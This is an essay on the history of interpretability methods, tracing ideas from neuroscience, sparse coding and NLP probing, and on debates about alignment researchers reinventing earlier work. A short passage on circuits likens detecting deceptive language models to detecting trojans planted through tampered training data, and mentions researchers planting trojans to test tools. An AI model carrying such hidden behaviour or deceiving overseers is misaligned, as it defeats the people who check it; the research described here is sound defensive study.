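Computer vision also borrowed some of the brain's anatomy. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the layers of the neocognitron, an image-recognition network, on the types of cell Hubel and Wiesel had described. Modern convolutional networks for images have a similar layout, although they learn from data what each neuron detects.

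A physiologist has to try one stimulus after another, but for an artificial neuron one can calculate which way to change the stimulus. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed activation maximisation, which looks for the image

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x and ρ fixes the image's overall size. The procedure starts from a random image and works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the favourable direction and repeats. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

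If a neuron only computes a weighted sum, doubling the image's contrast doubles the activation, so no image is best unless the image's norm is limited. With that limit, the best image is a scaled copy of the weights. Neurons in deeper layers have no such simple solution, so it is useful to search for the image that activates them most.

A size limit alone is not enough for large networks. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, an image has 10,000 pixels, and the activation changes by 0.1 per unit change in any one pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the activation then raises it by 10, though a person would barely see the difference. The search therefore tends to produce patterns like static, which excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. To avoid them, researchers maximise a(x) − λR(x) instead of the activation a(x) alone, where R(x) is a regulariser,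 a term that is large for unnatural images.

In their 2017 article "Feature Visualization", Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert compared ways of regularising images that are optimised to activate a neuron. One penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts and rotates the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third searches over the inputs of an image generator, which forces the result to resemble a photograph. Stronger regularisation gives clearer pictures, but more of what they show comes from the regulariser rather than the neuron.

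The synthetic images are also less informative than they look. In an experiment Judy Borowski and colleagues published in 2021, people predicted which of two photographs would activate a neuron more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images for that neuron, and 92% after seeing real photographs that strongly activated it. Hubel and Wiesel's approach of showing stimuli and recording responses worked better than its mathematical successor, at least for this task. Researchers also mostly use this approach for language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. They collect passages that activate a neuron and look for what the passages have in common.

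The question of what a single neuron responds to clearly came from neuroscience, but the origin of the method for answering it is less clear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the early studies of single artificial neurons as a homage to the neuron doctrine. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the notion of a "feature" from Hubel, Wiesel and Barlow to Olah's 2017 article. Some machine-learning researchers made the link themselves. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on frames from YouTube videos and asked whether it contained "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one kind of object. They found one for faces and computed its optimal stimulus, citing both Erhan's report and Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott, who had already computed optimal stimuli for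 a model of visual cells.

Erhan and colleagues presented activation maximisation as a way to compare deep networks, but physiologists had long before automated the same search for inputs that produce strong responses. In the 1970s Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou developed Alopex, in which a computer varied a pattern at random while recording from a frog's visual cell, and favoured the changes that came with stronger responses. Later papers on activation maximisation rarely mention Alopex, so the idea may well have been rediscovered. The rediscovery probably wasted little effort, because following the gradient is an obvious step for anyone who already trains networks by doing so.

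The neuron doctrine caused more trouble because some neurons, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes one in the paper's own small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neuroscientists had found mixed responses too, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies of them in animals from 2007 onwards. If one neuron can help represent many things, its preferred stimulus shows only part of what it does.

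### Sparse coding, compressed sensing and the meanings of words

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why visual cells respond to edges in the first place. They took small patches of nature photographs and described each patch I as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, multiplied by strengths aᵢ. A computer adjusted the patterns and the strengths to minimise

‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows as more patterns are used. The learned patterns were short, oriented edges, much like those that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to most strongly, although nothing in the procedure specified edges. Engineers developed the same idea for compressing and cleaning up signals. They called it dictionary learning, after the set of patterns, or "dictionary".

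Compressed sensing deals with a related problem in which the patterns are already known. A hundred measurements are normally too few to determine 1,000 unknown numbers, but in the mid-2000s David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others showed that they are often enough if most of the numbers are zero. The number of measurements needed to find k non-zero numbers among n grows roughly as k log(n/k). For 100 non-zero numbers among a million, that is about 920, ignoring a constant factor. The method looks for the sparsest answer that fits the measurements, usually by choosing the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

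Language researchers began to use these tools on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, about ten years before the tools became popular in interpretability. People can rarely interpret a single number in such a list. One test of whether they can shows them several words that score highly on the same dimension, plus one that doesn't, and asks them to pick the odd one out. According to Klindt and colleagues, Brian Murphy's team raised accuracy on this test from 46% to 92% in 2012 by converting the embeddings to a sparse form, and Manaal Faruqui's team raised it from 57% to 71% in 2015 with different embeddings. Murphy's team also found that the sparse form predicted brain scans about as well as the dense form.

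The most important of these steps for interpretability was *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016). It showed that the embedding of a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of the embeddings each sense would have had on its own, and that under the paper's model the weights match how common the senses are. For example, if "tie" meant a piece of clothing in 60% of its uses and a drawn match in the other 40%, its embedding would be close to 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the draw vector. The paper described the senses as lying in "linear superposition".

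Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same sum, so one cannot recover a word's senses from the sum alone. Arora and colleagues instead analysed all the words together and required each word's vector to be a combination of a few directions from a shared set of about 2,000. The same clothing direction can then help represent "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". This method is sparse coding, for which they cited a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field.

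### Superposition

A network could deal with polysemantic neurons in the same way if it stored features as overlapping directions, more of them than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks to find out when this happens. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then recover it by computing

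x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is an adjustable offset. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

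An example with three features in a plane shows why rarity matters. Their directions each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, and the offset is zero. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored point and the feature's direction. The dot product is 1 for a direction with itself and −½ for any two different directions.

| True strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
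|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is reconstructed exactly, because ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two. If two features are active at full strength, each appears to be at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears, and if all three are equally active, they cancel out.

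These errors are tolerable when the features are rarely active. If each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%. A network that gave each feature it represented its own dimension would avoid interference but lose the third feature.

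Compressed sensing can do better than the network here. When features 1 and 2 are both at full strength, the stored point is the same as for strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because adding equal amounts of all three features doesn't move the point. An algorithm that chooses the smallest total correctly picks 1, 1 and 0. But the toy network has only one multiplication and a ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing as upper limits on how much it can store. If each feature is active once in 1,000 inputs, the limit is around 145 features per dimension, again ignoring a constant factor.

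Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, measured the benefit of superposition more precisely by analysing almost the same network with ReLU replaced by an odd power, such as the cube. A network that stores features separately reduces its error by an amount proportional to the number of dimensions, d. With the cube and sufficiently rare features, superposition can reduce the error by an amount proportional to d³. For ten dimensions, that is up to 100 times as much, ignoring constant factors, if each feature is active less than about once in 1,000 inputs. This explains why training would favour superposition, though only in a model far simpler than a language model.

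In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is not a new idea. They compare it at length with compressed sensing and neural coding, and cite Donoho and the 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field. They also discussed their results with Piotr Indyk, who had helped to prove the limit they used, and with Dan Yamins, who uses artificial neural networks to study the brain. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues describe this as AI safety researchers importing an idea from applied mathematics.

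However, the paper's 57 references do not include Arora and colleagues, who had demonstrated superposition of word senses six years earlier and recovered the senses by sparse coding. The references also omit Paul Smolensky, who had formally defined a superposition principle for neural networks in 1990, as Klindt and colleagues point out, so this part looks like rediscovery. The team later added a discussion of sparse coding and thanked two readers for pointing out related work it had missed.

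### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, sparse coding should be able to find them. In the theory of vision, the active neurons are the sparse code for an image. Interpretability researchers instead treated the neurons' activity as the mixed signal to decode.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition, but this did not produce neurons that each respond to a single feature. They explain why with an example of one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron detects only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.82. If it detects two and the network guesses between their words, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that detects two features, even with no superposition.

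They then turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they trained on the activations x of a language model. Its first layer calculates the strength of each feature, and its second layer rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and Wₑ, b and bₑ are learned weights and offsets. Training minimises

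‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

the sum of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, just as in 1996. The main change is in how the program finds the strengths. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best strengths for each image, whereas an autoencoder calculates them in a single step.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before choosing an autoencoder, a weaker method that was easier to train on billions of examples. They also worried that the classic methods were too powerful and might find features that the network cannot use. In the example with three directions, a full search can recover strengths that the network's next layer would recover inaccurately.

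In the main experiment, they trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 features. Many of the features had clear meanings, such as Arabic script or hexadecimal code. When they repeated this with a second language model trained from a different random start, the typical feature had a counterpart in the second model with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the features reflect something about the models or their data rather than just accidents of one training run.

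This paper gives a much fuller history. It cites Faruqui, Arora and a 2017 paper in which Anant Subramanian and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to word embeddings. It credits an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge with the decision to focus on sparse autoencoders for language models, and reports that Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reached similar results in parallel. Both groups were responding to the 2022 paper on superposition. Bricken had previously published on a neuroscientific model of memory.

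The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a feature's true strength is 1, nothing else is active, and the autoencoder's estimate is f. Minimising (1 − f)² + λf gives f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Statisticians had known about this shrinkage since the 1990s from the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. In 2024 OpenAI researchers avoided it by keeping only the few strongest features for each input, a method that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published for image networks in 2013.

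A second side effect, called absorption, is harder to remove. Suppose a model represents a dog by two directions at right angles, one for "animal" and one for "dog", each with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each direction gives a penalty of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them gives a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn the combined feature, and its "animal" feature then fails to respond to dogs. This could matter a great deal if the general feature were "deception".

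Reconstruction is also imperfect, and the information it loses is clearly useful to the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

In 2026 researchers use sparse autoencoders mainly to explore a model and generate hypotheses. Greenspan and colleagues describe researchers looking at inputs that strongly activate a feature, often using a language model to draft a description of it, and then adding the feature to a hidden layer to see whether the output changes as expected. Researchers have largely stopped treating the dictionary as a definitive list of what the model represents. A larger dictionary may split a feature for scientists into separate ones for Einstein and Turing, and there may be no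 correct size. Related tools, such as transcoders, predict the next layer's activations instead of reconstructing the current ones, which helps researchers trace a computation through the model. When researchers already know which property they are looking for, a simple probe often works at least as well as a sparse autoencoder.

### Lesions, stimulation and their counterparts

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. He concluded that this region was necessary for speaking. Stimulating neurons gives complementary evidence about what they do. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they passed a weak current through a group of neurons that responded to one direction, the monkeys chose that direction more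 often.

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion: a researcher switches off part of a network and measures how much worse it performs. By the mid-1970s, the computer scientist Allen Newell had borrowed the term from biology for experiments that remove one component of an AI system. Ari Morcos, a neuroscientist by training, and colleagues at DeepMind later deleted neurons from image networks, both one at a time and in groups. In 2018 they reported that neurons with an obvious preference, such as for one class of object, were no more important to performance than neurons whose responses people couldn't make sense of. This was early evidence against relying on preferred stimuli.

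Researchers can switch a neuron off by setting its activation to zero, but this may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, especially if the neuron normally stays near 5. They therefore often substitute its average activation or its value on another input.

Redundancy is a more serious problem. If either of two components can produce an answer alone, removing one has no effect, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Brains can compensate for damage, usually over weeks or months. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that language models can do so immediately. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss on the same input, without further training.

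Activation patching is more precise than ablation because it copies one activation from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher records the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then replaces one activation in the Colosseum run with its recorded value. If the model now favours "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

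To measure the effect, let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum).

If D is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 2 after patching, the share is 6/8, or 75%. Shares for different components don't have to add up to 100%, because components can duplicate or depend on one another.

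Patching's documented origins are in statistics, and its resemblance to a very precise neuroscience experiment was mostly noticed afterwards. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used interventions of this kind to study gender bias in language models. They took the method from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, and cited Judea Pearl's work on it. Social scientists and epidemiologists had used mediation analysis for decades.

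Steering corresponds to stimulation. A researcher adds a chosen direction v to a layer's activations h during a run:

h′ = h + αv.

One can obtain v by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtracting one average from the other. A feature from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as v. In 2024 Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

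Steering has roots in both computer vision and neuroscience. Computer-vision researchers had been adding directions to the hidden layers of image generators since about 2015, for example to make a face smile. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues explicitly based their approach on cognitive neuroscience. They cited the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who distinguished between explaining cognition through connections among individual neurons and explaining it through patterns across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues took the second approach.

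### What complete access changes

Neuroscientists usually record from a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons. Their electrodes drift, the animal gets tired, and the same stimulus never produces exactly the same response twice. In an artificial network, researchers can read every activation and weight, run an input again with identical results, and change one number while holding everything else constant. Patching would be impossible without this, since it requires two runs that differ only where the researcher chooses. Sharkey and colleagues say that this level of access and control isn't possible in biology.

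Researchers can also calculate gradients through the whole network, which nobody can do in a brain. They can use one backward pass to estimate how small changes to thousands of components would each affect the output, then carry out exact interventions on the most promising ones.

Even with exact access, researchers have to choose which interventions to try. A model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs of them, and redundant groups may contain more than two. Researchers also have to decide whether to alter neurons, directions or some other unit.

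In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much neuroscience's own methods could reveal with complete access to a system. They applied the field's standard methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in early Apple and Atari machines, while it ran three video games. They could record all 3,510 transistors without noise, and they could check the conclusions because engineers already knew how the chip worked.

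The methods found plenty of structure but explained very little. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and found some whose removal stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but didn't affect the other two games. These transistors performed elementary operations that the game happened to need at that point, though a neuroscientist might have called them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Some transistors' activity was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in displaying it. Statistical summaries of the activity revealed patterns such as the chip's clock, but not the organisation of its registers and arithmetic units.

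The experiment is relevant to interpretability because the experimenters had access to the system's internals, which is supposed to be interpretability's main advantage. If ablating a component stops a language model from refusing dangerous requests, the component may detect danger, or it may do something as general as recognising that the user has asked a question. Researchers can reduce the risk of misinterpreting the component by testing on many more than three tasks and by checking that both removing and adding it have the predicted effects. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos drew a similar lesson from neuroscience in 2020, when they urged interpretability researchers to rely less on appealing pictures and to state falsifiable hypotheses.

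The chip is an imperfect analogy for a trained network. Engineers designed the chip so that the same transistors serve every program, and most useful descriptions of it are at the level of registers and instructions. A trained network has no such design, and some directions in its activation space do seem to correspond to concepts. Jonas and Kording's most useful contribution may be their test, which applies a method to a system whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers now do this too. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. A method that cannot recover the program from those weights is unlikely to succeed on a trained network.

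### Back into neuroscience

Neuroscientists have taken back activation maximisation, along with later improvements to it. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to images. They used the network to compute the image that should excite each neuron most, then showed those images to the same mice. The neurons responded more strongly to them than to the comparison images, and many of the computed images were more complex than the simple edges described in textbooks. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did much the same with monkeys that year, and could partly control the activity of groups of neurons by choosing which images to show. The method works on animals because researchers can get the gradients it needs from the artificial network instead of the brain.

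The return of sparse features to neuroscience is at an earlier stage. In 2023, Klindt and colleagues looked for meaningful directions in artificial networks and in recordings of neurons responding to images. In both, combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that brains may also store compressed features and compute with them directly. Testing this will probably be much harder than it was for language models, since Bricken and colleagues needed billions of samples from every neuron in a layer, and no brain recording comes close to that.

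## Complaints that alignment researchers reinvented existing work, and the replies

Several researchers have complained that alignment researchers, particularly those working on interpretability, repeat or rename work from other parts of AI. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the most detailed complaints in a series of blog posts in early 2023. He gave a milder version later that year in an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan. Casper worked on interpretability himself and knew the people he was criticising. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much. He had also co-written a survey of interpretability in which only four of the 21 subsections drew substantially on work by AI safety researchers.

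### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's longest complaint is about superposition and polysemantic neurons. Since 2012, Yoshua Bengio and others had studied "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several factors. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to unrelated features, and in 2020 they called them "polysemantic". According to Casper, their 2020 article mentioned the older literature only once and without a citation, although "entanglement" was then the more common term. He thinks the new vocabulary left two groups working on the same problem under different names.

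The charge is fair for polysemantic neurons, but superposition is a narrower idea than entanglement. If one neuron's activity is the sum of two features and another's is their difference, both neurons are polysemantic, but adding and subtracting their activities recovers the features. That doesn't work for three independent features in two neurons, which is a case of superposition. Research on disentanglement mostly tries to isolate a few important factors, such as the lighting in a picture, whereas superposition matters most when there are very many rare features. "Toy Models of Superposition", Anthropic's 2022 paper, explains this difference and suggests that superposition may be one reason disentangling is hard. Casper acknowledged that this paper discussed related work much more thoroughly than the earlier articles.

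In the interview, Casper gave softmax linear units as an example. This 2022 method makes the neurons in a layer compete to be active, which reduces polysemanticity. This kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, was an old remedy, and the image network AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012. Filan pointed out that the 2022 paper mentions lateral inhibition, so this hardly seemed to be reinvention. Casper agreed that its authors probably knew the earlier work. His concern, a weaker but more plausible charge than reinvention, was that readers in the AI safety community would hear about this technique and not about the others.

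The older literature also included a warning, a 2019 proof by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that no method can recover disentangled factors from unlabelled data without some further assumption about the model or the data. Sparse autoencoders already assume sparsity, an idea taken from sparse coding, so their designers probably lost little by missing the warning.

### Contrast-consistent search and probing

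A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains one to tell whether a language model represents a statement as true, without using any labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave a model each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average activations for each answer, so that the classifier could not simply detect the word "Yes". The classifier then assigned the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimised

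[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, corrected for bias, averaged 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7%.

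Casper said that "contrastive probing" would be a better name for the method and that the paper by Burns and colleagues ignored the literature on probing. He was right about the citations, since the paper calls its classifier a probe but cites none of the standard papers on probing and discusses related work only on prompting and truthfulness. Casper also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised" because the method needs paired statements, though he called this a nitpick.

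By 2022, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been using probes for about six years and knew how probes could mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that many probing methods had seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) identified a related weakness in CCS. They proved that a classifier can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. For example, it could output 1 and 0 for the two versions of every question with an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 for the two versions of every other question. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and the other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance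 at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many runs, CCS had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Reading the older work might have prompted such a test earlier. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking what a probe's accuracy means with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn meaningless labels. But the theorem is specific to the CCS loss, so nobody could have found it in the older work. Burns and colleagues had also run their own checks and found that a classifier trained on one task often worked on quite different ones.

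Alignment researchers reconnected CCS to probing within about a year. Farquhar and colleagues at Google describe CCS as a way of training probes and cite Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2016 paper on probes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which presents a method meant to stop such techniques from picking up irrelevant features, cites the same paper and uses the older term in its title.

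### Circuits, programs and trojans

A circuit is a group of network components that together perform a task. Casper divides the work of explaining one into thinking of a hypothesis and testing it. He argues that the first step resembles three problems that computer scientists have long known to be hard:

- program synthesis, if the researcher starts from a description of the task
- program induction, if the researcher starts from examples of inputs and outputs
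- translation between programming languages, if the researcher starts from the network's weights

In his view, interpretability researchers had succeeded only because they chose tasks so simple that a person could guess the program.

One commenter on his post replied that this was possible but "far from obvious", and that calling it reinvention was "far too strong". Small examples have often led scientists to theories that later worked on large ones. Filan objected that an interpretability researcher has all three kinds of information at once. He added that partial understanding can be useful, as with a type checker, which catches certain errors in a program without working out everything the program does. Casper liked this idea but knew of little work that pursued it.

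The commenter was right about reinvention, since Casper doesn't name any finding about circuits that program synthesis researchers had already published. He had noticed a resemblance between the two fields and predicted from it that circuit research would not scale unless researchers automated the search for hypotheses. That search looks less daunting now than in 2023, because Casper cited language models' limited success at translating between programming languages, and they have since become very good at it.

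Casper also described detecting deceptive models as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network, usually by tampering with its training data. In both cases the bad behaviour appears only on rare inputs. Another commenter called this "a big stretch", because whether a model is being deceptive depends on its reasoning, and a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. The comparison is still useful for testing interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues planted trojans in networks and checked which tools helped find them.

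### Causal scrubbing and a forgotten citation

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits. A commenter on Casper's post suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. The Stanford AI Lab traces work on causal abstraction to 2020, when Atticus Geiger and colleagues used an early version to study how language models handle negation. They later developed the theory from proposals by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

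The two methods are similar but swap in different activations. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. To test this with causal abstraction, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from 4 + 5 + 6. The hypothesis predicts an answer of 9 + 3, or 12. With causal scrubbing, the researcher instead takes the activations from an input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, such as 0 + 3 + 8, and the answer should still be 6. One participant in the discussion noted that causal scrubbing compares the network's outputs only with one another, never with the hypothesis's output, but thought the two methods might still accept and reject mostly the same hypotheses.

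One of the people behind causal scrubbing replied that they had known Geiger's work well and thought it differed in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it. The group later published a detailed comparison of the two methods, which makes the explanation credible. Someone judging only by citations would have counted this as a rediscovery.

### Two communities studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how such overlaps came about. NLP researchers were studying the internal workings of language models by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject its own track in 2020. These researchers studied attention patterns and individual neurons, trained probes, and sometimes intervened in the network to test their conclusions.

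Mechanistic interpretability started in computer vision. Olah coined the term to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's decision. Many of his colleagues distrusted these maps, and one had told him that all interpretability research was worthless. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider his approach crucial and new within computer vision. In 2021 his group turned to language models, where a community was already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

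Mechanistic interpretability researchers and NLP researchers had few chances to meet. Until mid-2023, the former mostly shared their results on blogs, online forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some AI safety researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many newcomers came through a training programme for AI safety rather than a degree in NLP, and popular reading lists often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers, in turn, didn't know that the new community existed. Machine-learning researchers in general also paid more attention to vision than to language. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

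Activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another, has been credited to the wrong paper. In 2022 Neel Nanda wrote a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability that attributed the technique to a paper published that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig's group and Geiger's group had each applied it to neural networks in 2020, and the publication dates confirm this. Vig's group started from mediation analysis and Geiger's from causal abstraction, so the two probably arrived at it independently. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, co-wrote both Vig's paper and Meng's, so the researchers who used the technique had not forgotten where it came from. The error began with Nanda's guide, which many newcomers read first.

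Nanda's guide also classified patching as mechanistic but Meng's paper, which used patching, as non-mechanistic. This supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument that the label "mechanistic" had come to describe who wrote a paper as much as what methods it used.

When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Belinkov welcomed a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on controlling language models through their representations, but said it failed to engage with about five years of work on the subject. The paper was evidently *Representation Engineering*, which had credited cognitive neuroscience. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when researchers reinvented probing again.

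These posts are good evidence that several specialists recognised their own methods in the newer work, but poor evidence of how often this happened, because people rarely post about a paper that cites everything it should. They also can't establish what the newer authors had read, as the case of causal scrubbing shows. Specialists benefit from receiving credit, and one person replying to Casper called complaints about missing citations a running joke in academia. Casper answered that he worried more about confusion and redundant work than about citations, but neither he nor Saphra and Wiegreffe measured how much effort anyone had wasted.

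The critics' best evidence that reinvention causes problems is that researchers keep repeating the same methodological arguments. In 2018 and 2021, NLP researchers used interventions to check whether a network relied on the information a probe found in it. By 2024, researchers were again arguing for such checks, this time for sparse autoencoders.

The newer community also discovered things the older one had not. NLP researchers had described how individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, behave. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, for instance by predicting B after ABABA. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, say the finding excited their community.

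### Formal methods under other names

In 2024 a researcher at Ericsson argued more broadly, in an online survey of four alignment topics, that alignment preprints often miss relevant peer-reviewed work because that work uses different terms. The researcher offered other explanations, including that some authors may leave out related research on purpose, or know of it but explore it only superficially.

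The charge is correct for debate and formal argumentation. It is half right for learning from preferences, where alignment researchers cited the statistics of choice but were slow to use voting theory. The survey makes an exception for cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work together for people's benefit, and praises the main paper on open problems in that area for covering related work well.

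For interpretability, the survey recommends formal verification, which means proving that a network behaves in a certain way on every input in some range. A verifier might prove, for example, that an aircraft's controller never turns towards an oncoming plane. The survey reports, citing a personal communication, that modern tools can verify properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds. But the largest language models are about a thousand times bigger, and somebody first has to state the desired property mathematically, which nobody knows how to do for honesty. A proof about a network's outputs also needn't explain how the network produces them, so verification is useful alongside mechanistic interpretability but serves a different purpose. The survey aims to show that such work is relevant, and says that it won't detail how the work could solve alignment problems.

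One reader was glad to learn about argumentation games, but compared some of the other complaints to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite one on mice. Psychologists should know that research on mice exists but don't need to discuss it in every paper. The survey's author agreed that nobody has to cite everything and asked only that researchers browse the literature for similar keywords. That would catch some omissions, but a keyword search is likely to miss the older work if it uses different terms, as the survey argues it does.

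### The case for starting afresh

Some critics thought Casper undervalued reinvention. One wrote that reframing old ideas is worthwhile and that he had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper himself gave a good argument for reframing in the interview with Filan. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church defined computation in very different ways, Turing with an imaginary machine and Church with a notation called the lambda calculus. The definitions were equivalent, but having both was useful. Turing's gave theorists a natural way to measure time and memory, while Church's became the basis of a family of programming languages. However, Turing proved the equivalence almost immediately, so people on each side could use the other's results. Two groups get much less out of having two vocabularies if they never discover that their work overlaps.

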